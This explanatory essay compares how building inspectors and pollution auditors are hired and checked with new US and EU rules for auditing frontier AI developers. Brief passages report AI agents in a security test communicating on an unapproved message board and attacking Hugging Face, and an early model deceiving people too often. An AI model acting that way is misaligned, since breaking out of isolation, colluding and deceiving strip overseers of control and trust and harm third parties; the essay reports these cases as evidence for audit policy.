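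By September 2025 some procedures were improving. The regulator had begun to let its specialists and builders' designers contact each other directly, and to hold discussions before an application. It was also starting to approve large projects in stages, so a builder could get the foundations approved before finalising every other detail. The government was moving the regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety agency. Both witnesses thought things were getting better, but neither gave approval times, so their evidence does not show how much waits had fallen.

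The regulator was still under strain in May 2026. The panel heard that the regulator's high-rise work was putting pressure on its other job, overseeing the building control profession. The panel also saw a conflict in having one organisation decide on high-rise buildings and supervise the people who decide on other buildings. It suggested that the government consider a separate national body for high-rise decisions, and warned against changing the rest of the system faster than the people running it could manage.

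The wider dispute over safety and housing supply continues. EconoTimes' *UK Opens Building Safety Review as Housing Delivery Faces Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the government opened an independent review of the building safety regime on 7 December 2026, led by Professor Jennifer Rubin. The review will examine whether the government can keep protecting residents while supporting the building of safe and affordable homes.

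### What private inspectors say

The private certifiers' association disputed the argument about incentives before the panel had finished its work. Ettles told the Lords committee that nobody put commercial pressure on his firm. A member then compared building control to company auditors who depend on big clients. Ettles replied that there were always "bad players" but that he had no evidence of certifiers giving in to clients. He added that he could be convicted of a crime if he let commercial interest influence a decision.

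One of his arguments fits the earlier model well. He said finding competent staff was a major problem for private firms, but finding clients was not. When inspectors are scarce, a firm that loses a client can soon replace it. That lowers V, the client's value to the certifier, so the certifier loses less by being strict. The effect may be real, but it would weaken in a slump, when builders start fewer projects and firms compete harder for them. It also doesn't stop a firm from taking on more jobs than it can inspect properly.

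Ettles and the panel also differ on how serious the shortage is. He told the committee that nearly 4,000 registered inspectors handled almost 300,000 applications a year, about 90% of them small. That is about 75 each, though some inspectors are trainees who need supervision and a single application can cover 200 houses. He thought there would be nearly enough inspectors if they did only building control and left other tasks, such as dangerous structures and warranties, to others. Stimpson had told the committee earlier that council inspectors are the people who go out at two in the morning after a gas explosion, and that councils need to keep them for this.

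Stimpson thought it was easier to regulate from the public sector, which faces public and political scrutiny, and said some construction companies wanted the least intervention at the lowest price. But she did not want to end private building control, because the country did not have enough inspectors to do without it. She and Ettles agreed that low council pay was a problem. She said private firms paid double, while he said the difference was 10% to 20% for some of his staff.

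Ettles also argued that the new regulator's audits would catch firms that let commercial interests affect their decisions. He said the regulator had audited about 20% of council departments and 20% of private firms in the first year. But he complained that it had not told the industry what it found, so inspectors could not learn from one another's mistakes. Without published results, outsiders also cannot judge whether the audits support his confidence in private firms.

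## Do random assignment and second checks work?

The English panel proposes assigning inspectors to projects. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment with factories in India, which combined random assignment with second checks and cut false reports by about 80%. Turkey has assigned building inspectors electronically since 2019, but the effect on its buildings is still unknown. Japan lets owners choose their inspectors, but since 2007 it has also required a second review of the structural calculations for larger buildings.

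### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times a year, for about a day each time, measures the pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the High Court, which created the scheme, required audit teams to renew their certification every two years and allowed the regulator to ban firms that filed false reports. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, a limit similar to one New South Wales later considered for certifiers.

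The safeguards did little. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some reports cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, auditors often could not have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

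Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized factories that needed a private audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 of them in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment:** the researchers assigned each factory an auditor, which it had to use.
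- **Central payment:** a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
- **Back-checks:** engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- **Accuracy bonuses:** in the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

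The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and dividing by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely they varied. For example, an auditor might report 28 milligrams per litre for a measure of organic waste, just under the limit of 30, when the back-check found 191, about the average. The standard deviation was 203, so the score would be (28 − 191) ÷ 203, or about −0.8. A perfect match would score zero. Each auditor's overall score combined the results for six water and three air pollutants.

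### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for dust from their boilers. Back-checks at the same factories found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| Factories | Auditors' dust readings in the band | Back-check readings in the band |
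|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The new system reduced this clustering but did not end it. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system lowered that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at factories under the new system than at factories under the old one. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

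Factories in the new system also polluted less. Duflo and colleagues measured emissions about six months after the last audits and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at factories in the old system. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the result, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

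The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Honest reports cut pollution mainly among the worst polluters, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. Factories at more than ten times the limit faced a closure notice or lost their electricity in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% for those just above the limit.

The researchers estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory, including the cost of cutting pollution, and brought benefits of about $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive.

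### Which part made the difference?

The experiment cannot show which parts of the new system worked, because every factory in that system got the whole package. Testing the parts separately would have required one group of factories with only random assignment, another with only back-checks, and so on. With 473 factories, those groups would have been too small to give meaningful results.

The parts probably also depend on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money and still invent readings. If the regulator back-checks auditors but factories still choose them, auditors can still win business through a reputation for leniency. An assigned auditor whose fee does not cover the laboratory tests may skip them.

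There is some weaker evidence on individual parts of the new system. After allowing for earlier trends, the pollution readings that its auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses improved accuracy, although something else could have changed at the same time. Some of the improvement came before the bonuses, because auditors in the new system were already reporting more pollution in the first year.

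The evidence for back-checks comes from the end of the experiment, when the colleges also checked some factories in the old system without warning. Audit firms that had just had a client checked this way then reported more accurately at other factories in the old system. This tentative finding suggests that an unexpected check on one job can make an auditor's reports on other jobs more accurate. It also gives a reason to doubt Florida's new law, which nearly rules out back-checks.

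### Turkey stops owners choosing

In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. In 2019, Turkey created an audit market for buildings in which the audited party did not.

Private inspection in Turkey grew out of the Marmara earthquake of August 1999, which killed more than 17,000 people. Before the earthquake, a single engineer or architect took technical responsibility for each building. In 2001, Law 4708 gave the job to licensed firms in 19 pilot provinces, and in 2011 the system spread to the whole country. İnce and Soylu (2024) explain in *6 Şubat 2023 Kahramanmaraş Depremleri Sonrası Yapı Denetim Sisteminin Değerlendirilmesi* that architects and engineers must own these firms, which may do no other business. The firms check the soil reports, drawings and structural calculations, then inspect the materials and the work on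 site. Public buildings and some small ones are exempt.

The law let the owner choose the inspection firm, but in practice many firms depended on contractors for repeat business. Mondaq describes the later reform as an attempt to break these close commercial ties. In TBMM's *Kahramanmaraş Merkezli Depremlerin Sonuçlarının Tüm Yönleriyle Araştırılması* (2023), the minutes of a parliamentary inquiry, Gökan Zeybek, an architect and member of parliament, said that competing firms had cut the official fee by up to half. He said they had also listed elderly, retired professionals who never visited a site and left many decisions to the contractor.

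Zeybek also described the opposite problem. Some council planning officials secretly owned or part-owned inspection firms, and builders in their areas had to use those firms, which gave no discount. Public officials who steer work to a firm can therefore corrupt inspection too, which is a reason to let a computer assign the firms.

Since 1 January 2019, the environment ministry's electronic system has assigned an inspection firm to each project. The reform changed other rules on the same day, according to Hergüner Bilgen Üçer's *Significant Amendments Made To Building Inspection Legislation* (2019). The parties can end an inspection contract only in limited circumstances, so a contractor cannot easily get rid of a strict firm. A formula sets the fee by multiplying the building's floor area by an official cost per square metre and then by a percentage.

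The formula was meant to stop discounting, but it doesn't guarantee that the fee is high enough. Nazmi Şahin, who heads an association of inspection firms, told the inquiry that the rate was 1.5% of the construction cost. On a flat that costs 100,000 lira to build, the firm gets 1,500 lira, which also has to cover laboratory tests and tax. Şahin wanted 4%. He had an interest in a higher fee, but Zeybek, who was criticising the firms, also said that nobody could do the work properly at that price. The inquiry's chairman agreed that fees were low and said he had received many complaints that inspectors did not visit sites.

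Random assignment also gave firms jobs they did not want. In the province of Muğla, a firm might have to travel for about six hours to reach a site, and in Istanbul traffic the trip could take two or three. Fees for small buildings are low, so firms tried to avoid the ones they drew in the lottery. Zeybek had telephoned one firm to ask why an owner had been waiting three months for a contract. A system that pays the same percentage everywhere needs smaller districts or a travel allowance. Otherwise, some owners will struggle to get an inspector.

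Independence from contractors has not given the inspection firms much power over them. Şahin complained that the law made the firms responsible without giving them authority. He described a building in İskenderun where the firm had stopped work at 35% completion and ended its contract. Construction somehow continued, and the building later collapsed in an earthquake. His colleagues said they had tried to stop crews from pouring connected parts of a concrete frame on different days, which can leave weak joints. They said some councils told them that no rule forbade it and threatened them with penalties. Zeybek asked why they did not refuse permission, as they did when the steel was wrong.

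### The 2023 earthquakes

On 6 February 2023, two earthquakes of magnitude 7.7 and 7.6 struck southern Turkey and killed more than 50,000 people there. Şahin told the inquiry that about one in 560 of the buildings that private firms had inspected in the 11 affected provinces collapsed (272 of 151,990). By his count, private firms had inspected only three of the 2,355 buildings that collapsed in Malatya.

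These figures come from the firms' own association and do not isolate the effect of inspection. Inspected buildings are newer, so they also tend to have better concrete, ribbed steel bars and designs that follow later earthquake codes. Japan's experience suggests how much such changes can matter. GFDRR's *Converting Disaster Experience into a Safer Built Environment*, a World Bank report, finds that only 3% of the buildings that collapsed in the 1995 Kobe earthquake were built after 1981, when Japan strengthened its earthquake code. Private inspectors cannot explain why the newer buildings did better, because Japan did not introduce them until 1998.

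Turkish government figures are even less useful for judging inspection. An early count on 14 February 2023 found that 132 of 9,146 collapsed buildings, or 1.4%, dated from after 1999. By September officials said only that more than 90% were older than that, so the share of newer buildings could have been almost 10%. Both figures divide buildings at 1999, but private inspection began in 2001 in some provinces and in 2011 in others. Neither includes the number of buildings of each age that stayed up, which is needed to calculate a collapse rate.

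A fairer test would compare buildings put up between 2001 and 2011 in the pilot provinces with those put up in the other eight affected provinces. The pilot provinces, Hatay, Gaziantep and Adana, had private inspection from 2001, while the others had it only from 2011. The comparison would have to account for differences in soil and shaking, and for amnesties for illegal building work. Turkey has had more than ten amnesties since 2001, according to the Baker Institute's *Lessons From the 2023 Kahramanmaraş Earthquake*, and each could leave in place unsafe changes made after inspection.

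Şahin said councils in the eight provinces had rushed permits out because inspection was about to become compulsory in 2011, and he urged the inquiry to count the permits they had issued in November and December 2010. If he was right, some of the builders who most wanted to avoid inspection put up the last uninspected buildings, which would make inspection look more effective than it was.

Some inspected buildings failed. İnce and Soylu describe a 15-storey complex in Hatay, finished in 2013, whose collapse killed more than 200 people. A private firm had inspected it, but the owner had chosen that firm under the old rules, so the collapse is not evidence against random assignment. Sanal Şantiye's *İMO deprem raporunu açıkladı* reports that the Chamber of Civil Engineers also found that some buildings only a few years old had collapsed or been heavily damaged.

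There is no clean test of the 2019 reform because it began everywhere on the same day, so no province kept the old system for comparison. The fee rules changed at the same time, and a new earthquake code had appeared in 2018. Builders had only four years to finish buildings under the new system before the earthquakes. İnce and Soylu interviewed staff at four inspection firms in two other provinces and concluded that some problems between firms and contractors had continued, but four firms are too few to show whether those problems had become rarer.

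Basic figures are missing too. Three years after the earthquakes, a member of the Turkish parliament was still asking the government how many inspected buildings had collapsed.

Turkey could still learn a lot by testing finished buildings. Engineers could take concrete samples from similar blocks that received permits in 2018 and 2019 and compare their strength with the strength specified in each building's design. Using each building's own design as the standard would make the change in the earthquake code matter less. For new buildings, Turkey tightened its rules on concrete samples in February 2024. Chambers' *Construction Law 2025* (2025) reports that the rules standardise who handles the samples and require closer supervision when crews pour concrete. An honest inspector can still pass weak concrete if somebody swaps the sample on its way to the laboratory.

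### Japan's forged calculations

In Japan, a building's owner can submit the design to the local government or to a private firm. Most owners choose a private firm because it is usually faster, and by 2016 private firms handled about 80% of design approvals. The checker has almost no discretion and must approve any design that meets the technical rules. Private inspection has helped more buildings get a final inspection. Before 1998, fewer than 40% of new buildings got one, because each official had more than 600 approvals a year to handle. By 2016 the figure was over 90%, according to GFDRR.

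In 2005, investigators discovered that an architect, Hidetsugu Aneha, had fabricated data that made buildings appear earthquake-resistant. Dozens of hotels and apartment blocks were at risk of collapse in a serious earthquake, according to The Japan Times' *Housing snag to hit GDP* (2007). Both private firms and local governments had approved his designs. A court sentenced him to five years in prison.

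Client choice may have encouraged quick checks, but it does not explain why public officials missed the forgeries too. A checker who confirms only that the documents are complete and the final figures meet the code will pass a well-made forgery. To catch it, even an assigned checker would have to repeat the calculation or have enough experience to notice that the columns look too thin.

The government responded with a revised law, which took effect in 2007. A separate body must now review the structural calculations for larger buildings before approval, such as reinforced concrete buildings at least 20 metres high and steel buildings with four or more storeys. Sumi (2007), in *Revised Building Standard Law and the Present Conditions of the Correspondence*, lists three other changes made alongside the review: more detailed technical rules, new certification for structural software, and stricter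 examination and inspection.

Construction slowed abruptly. Housing starts were 44% lower in September 2007 than a year earlier, and 35% lower in October, according to The Tokyo Reporter. The government cut its growth forecast from 2.1% to 1.3%, partly because of the housing slump. The bank Credit Suisse lowered its own from 2.9% to 1.7%.

The second review was one of four changes, so it may not have caused most of the slump. Sumi partly blames poor publicity, which left people in the industry confused about the new rules. Some of the missing projects may only have been delayed. Japan could probably have avoided some of the damage by publishing worked examples, training reviewers and starting with the riskiest buildings. England's regulator for high-rise homes later had similar problems when applicants did not know what it wanted.

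It is much less clear what the second review caught. A count of rejected designs would help, but only if it separated dangerous errors from missing paperwork. Even a low count might mean the review was working, because engineers have less reason to forge calculations they expect a second expert to read.

A second review adds less when both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 of every 100 forged calculations. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second catches 21 of the 30 that the first missed, and nine get past both. Now suppose 20 of the 100 are so well made that nobody could detect them from the documents, and each reviewer independently misses one in eight of the other 80. Each still misses 30, but about 21 now get past both. In that case, rereading the same file would add little, so the second reviewer needs different evidence, such as a fresh calculation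 from the drawings.

Japan also checked buildings that had already been approved. After the scandal, NILIM, a state research institute, helped verify a sample of 103 buildings that private firms had passed, along with 389 apartment blocks across the country. Back-checks like this delay no new projects and can show which checkers are careless, but they find faults only after approval, when fixing them may be very expensive.

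An earlier example suggests that checks during construction also help. In the 1995 Kobe earthquake, houses financed by a government lender that required an inspection partway through construction did better than others. The lender's borrowers may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but it does concern how buildings performed in an actual earthquake.

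### Bribes and missing skills

An assigned inspector no longer has to please the builder to get the next job, but the builder can still offer a bribe. In the earlier model, the certifier had a 2% chance of being caught and expected to lose only $4,000 by passing a defect, so any larger bribe would be worth taking. If back-checkers revisited 20% of the certifier's work and always found such defects, the bribe would have to exceed $40,000. Many builders would then find it cheaper to fix the defect.

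Raising inspectors' pay may do little without such checks. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. They also warn that back-checkers could collude with auditors over time, which a two-year experiment might not reveal. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the back-checks were not allowed to audit the same class of factory, so they did not compete with the auditors for work.

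Inspectors can also face violent pressure on site, and assigning them by lottery does not protect them from it. Şahin told the Turkish inquiry that building workers had assaulted inspectors, and that one inspector in Gaziantep had his nose broken in 2020.

A lottery also cannot choose a competent inspector if too few are available. When Japan first opened the work to private firms, their inexperienced staff asked local officials for so much guidance that the officials' workload rose. Random assignment can also waste knowledge, because each new inspector has to learn how a complicated building works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is costly. For a large building, that would mean keeping the same inspector from the first drawings to completion.

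Back-checks are harder to arrange for buildings than for factories. A factory is still producing waste ten days after the auditor leaves, so a second person can take the same measurement. The steel in a foundation is visible only until the crew pours the concrete, often within a day or so of the inspection. A back-checker must either arrive before the pour or use scanners and drills afterwards. The builder will want to know who pays for any delay or drilling damage.

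## Who audits AI developers, and who hires the auditors?

AI developers mostly choose their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to have a yearly audit, but they will still hire their own auditors. California and Connecticut are starting to register or approve auditors, though neither state requires any developer to use one.

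### The auditors

METR, a nonprofit, tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. It relies on donations and does not charge developers for evaluations, although it has accepted computing credits and free access to models from them. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, METR could read the model's written reasoning as well as its answers, and OpenAI answered questions about the model. In return, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report before METR published it. METR disclosed this condition.

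An evaluator that charges no fee can still lose something by being strict. For METR, that would be early access to a client's next AI model, which corresponds to V, the value of a client, in the earlier model.

METR has also published findings awkward for a developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. But a developer has more reason to give investigators access after such an incident than before an ordinary release.

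Apollo Research, based in London, sells tests of whether AI models deceive the people who use or supervise them. In 2025 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it deceived people too often. Anthropic released a later version after further training, and the public learned of Apollo's advice from Anthropic's own report on the model.

Governments also test models. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and developers give them access under formally voluntary agreements. The institutes publish some of their results, but the British one does not certify models as safe.

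Other firms certify how a company manages its AI work. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers matters such as who is responsible for risk and how staff record their decisions. The company pays an accredited firm to audit it. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate shows that a company has a process for managing risk, but not whether a particular model could help somebody build a weapon.

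The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links certification to insurance. Companies whose AI agents pass an audit against its standard can buy insurance for harm the agents cause. Like a French building insurer, whoever provides that insurance loses money if the audit misses a fault that later leads to a claim.

### The laws compared

| Law | Who must have an audit | Who hires the auditor | Who receives what | Dates |
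|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Developers above a computing and a revenue threshold | The developer | The developer gets the full report; officials and the public get a redacted one | Yearly from 1 January 2028 |
| California, SB 813 | Nobody | A developer that wants an audit | The state gets a yearly report on each IVO's methods | Designation rules due by 1 January 2028 |
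| California, AB 1405 | Nobody | The company that wants or needs the audit | The audited company gets the report | Registration compulsory for auditors from 1 January 2029 |
| Connecticut, pilot programme | Nobody | A developer that wants verification | The state gets data and a yearly report from each IVO | 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Developers above a computing, a revenue and a spending threshold | The developer | Rules for submitting IVO reports still to be written | Yearly, starting within a year of enactment |

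New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, does not require audits, because legislators dropped that requirement from an earlier version. Virginia has told its officials to study whether a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs) would work, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Illinois therefore has the only compulsory audit of frontier developers in the United States.

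### What Illinois will require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, applies its audit requirement to any "large frontier developer". This means a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the first training run. Because it measures computing power rather than ability, a company that builds a very capable model more efficiently could stay below the threshold and avoid the audit.

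A company that qualifies later has 90 days to start having audits. For example, if its revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029 and its audits must start from 1 April. From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which can fine them $1,000 a day if they don't. The agency will publish a list of those that have filed, which should help outsiders see which companies must be audited.

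The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks. The developer writes its own framework, but the act lists the subjects it must cover. These include how the developer decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, what safeguards it applies if they are, and how it prevents theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The framework must also cover risks from using the model inside the company.

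The act requires the developer to follow its own framework, so an auditor should notice if staff skipped a test that the framework includes. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material departures and assess the company's internal controls. But the act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough or whether a model is safe to release. A builder in the same position would write its own building code, on subjects chosen by the state, and the certifier would check the house against that code.

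The act requires developers to show auditors all the documents they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developers have published. Developers may require auditors to read the documents on site and may restrict note-taking and copying. The act also bans financial stakes between auditor and developer, and fees that depend on the audit's result.

A developer could probably hire its first auditor late in 2028, publish nothing until 2029, and still comply with the act. The framework duty starts on the same day as the audit duty, and the act sets no deadline for finishing a report.

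Only the state's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the audit and framework rules, for example by failing to have an audit or to follow the framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer may worry more about a published finding that it broke its own safety rules than about the fine.

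### Can Illinois officials read the full report?

Accounts of the act differ on how audit reports are disclosed. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The agency and the attorney general can also request access to the report, but the act grants it "with redactions".

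The confusion probably comes from a later section, which exempts any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" these officials from freedom of information requests. The section covers a report only if they happen to have it, for example because a developer volunteered it, and doesn't entitle them to one. DLA Piper also finds no explicit right for any state body to see the unredacted version. The developer must keep that version for as long as it deploys the model and five years afterward, so the attorney general might be able to obtain it in a lawsuit.

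Suppose an auditor finds that a company released a model without finishing the biological weapons tests in its framework. The full report names the tests and explains why staff skipped them. The company could remove these details on public safety grounds, arguing that they would help an attacker. The attorney general would then read that the company had departed from its framework, with only a general description of what had been removed from the report and why. That might be enough to start an investigation, but the attorney general would have difficulty telling whether the departure was serious.

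The act allows redactions only where necessary for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer makes the initial decision about what to redact, and the act assigns no one to compare the redacted and unredacted versions. In Florida, by contrast, a building certifier sends the record of each inspection directly to the local official.

Illinois will also require developers to report critical safety incidents to state officials within 72 hours and, normally every three months, to send the emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These reports could help officials decide which audits to question, although they come from the developers, not the auditors.

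### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, California's bill on IVOs, on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405. Some commentary says that SB 813 failed, but only a clause in an early version did. That clause would have given developers some protection from injury lawsuits if an IVO had certified their model. Under the signed text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a developer can use the audit in its defence and still lose.

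California's SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an independent verification organization (IVO) and how it can lose that status. Applicants must show their expertise and propose the tests and methods they would use. The agency must consider whether applicants are independent of the companies they assess, and must hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

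The June version of California's SB 813 would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and one setting a higher level of safety for IVOs to check (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). The final law has no commission and does not require the state to write either set. It mostly directs the agency to draw on existing standards, so two IVOs could hold similar models to different standards.

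Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting at least 12 months after its designation. The report covers the IVO's methods, changes in its funding or governance, and any changes to its application. It does not have to include what the IVO found at any company.

AB 1405 regulates auditors more broadly. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The agency will publish each auditor's details, including the standards it applies, and the public will be able to report misconduct. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, but it first gets a chance to contest the decision or correct the violation.

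A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack would not obviously count, so some of the most important work on frontier models may fall outside the registry. "State law" also appears to mean California law, so an audit done only for Illinois might be exempt. However, the two states' framework rules are so similar that many developers will probably want one audit to cover both.

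The auditor gives the audited company a report, which must describe any shortcomings, suggest remedies where appropriate and state what the auditor could not examine. AB 1405 does not require anyone to send the report to the state or publish it, but the auditor must keep it and the supporting evidence for at least ten years. Investigators could use those records after an accident, much as the Grenfell Tower Inquiry used the records of the council's inspector.

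Licensed accountants can meet many of the law's requirements by following their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board would investigate complaints against them. This suggests legislators expect accounting firms to compete for the work. Those firms know how to test a company's internal controls, but many would have to hire or borrow people who understand frontier models.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards requiring more audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". No audit duty in these laws begins before 2028, so the audit-related activity in 2027 would be preparation and new bills. Illinois developers will hire auditors for a year before California's registry becomes compulsory.

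### Connecticut's pilot

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) allows the state's Department of Consumer Protection to approve up to five IVOs for a pilot from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. Some descriptions give the earlier dates of July 2027 to June 2030, which come from a bill the legislature passed first (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, *An Act Concerning Online Safety*, 2026). The new act repeals and replaces that version, according to a later bill analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

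An organisation that wants to become an IVO has to say which harms it will check for. For each one, it proposes a definition of acceptable risk, a way to measure the risk and a target. One applicant might propose that a model should give dangerous medical advice in fewer than one in 10,000 test conversations. The department then decides whether to approve the applicant.

This lets the state compare several approaches without first writing its own standard, but it also lets each IVO help decide how strict its own test will be. Developers choose whether to take part and which IVO to use, so an IVO that proposes an easier target may attract more of them. The department can counter this by rejecting weak proposals, if it has staff who can recognise them. The act gives the department no new money for the pilot, which it must run "within available appropriations".

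Developers have a reason to volunteer for verification. If a model injures someone or damages property, the developer can argue in its defence that an IVO had verified the model against that kind of harm. The developer cannot use this defence if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required, or if the state brings the case.

Each IVO must share data with the department and report to it every year. The commissioner can withdraw an IVO's approval if an AI model it verified causes the type of harm the IVO was supposed to check for and the failure reflects a material weakness in the IVO's methods. In the earlier model, the threat of withdrawal raises L, the certifier's loss from being caught, but only by the value of the IVO's business in a small pilot.

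The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, with help from a University of Connecticut institute. The pilot will have run for at most 15 months by then, and approving the IVOs will take up some of that time. The evaluation may show whether developers want to take part, but it is very unlikely to show whether verified models cause less harm.

### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a two-level national system. A developer would need a yearly audit of its compliance with its own safety framework if it had trained a model above a computing threshold and, over the previous three years, had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million. The developer would hire the auditor, as in Illinois.

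Because the federal bill counts spending, it would cover some companies that fall below the Illinois revenue threshold, such as a start-up that had spent $3 billion on AI over three years and earned $200 million. A supporter quoted by Rep. Obernolte's office said that this approach spares smaller innovators from red tape.

The second level covers developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI and taken in more than $5 billion over three years. A federally licensed IVO would assess whether their safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Unlike the Illinois audit, this requires a judgement about safety. That judgement would be very difficult, because the IVO would have to weigh benefits such as faster medical research against a small chance of mass deaths.

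The Commerce Department would license the IVOs and write rules for submitting their reports securely. It would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. IVOs would have a good reason to report problems in writing, because an IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer was at fault for not carrying it out.

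Representatives introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

A developer can comply with the Illinois act by following a federal law instead, if the state's emergency management agency has designated that law as equivalent. One condition is that the federal law requires independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. The state laws also face political risk. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

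### The rules in Europe

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules with fines since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but the act does not require them to hire an outside auditor.

A voluntary code of practice goes further. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test these models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta declined. Signatories are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. They still pick the evaluator themselves.

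The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model. None of the three American states gives its officials this power. The power resembles that of state inspectors in New South Wales, who can enter an apartment site that a private certifier is already checking. Its effect on developers will depend on how often the Commission uses it.

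### What AI companies ask for

Anthropic has moved from supporting experiments with outside testing to asking for a legal requirement. In 2024 it expected some form of testing to become mandatory but thought it was too early to know what the standards should be. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft in a June 2026 essay that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. He wanted qualified third parties to test the models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government would block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

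That system is much stronger than Illinois's, where the auditor examines the company's compliance but a bad report does not stop a release. It is closer to building control, where nobody may move into a house until the official issues the certificate of occupancy.

The policy framework that Anthropic published with the essay would also give evaluators more freedom. They would see the developer's full risk report, use its most capable models and question its staff. They would then publish their own review, saying whether they disagreed with the company's conclusions and whether its redactions were appropriate. They could not reveal confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to criticise. This would fill part of the gap in Illinois, where the developer publishes the report and no independent party has to comment on what it removed.

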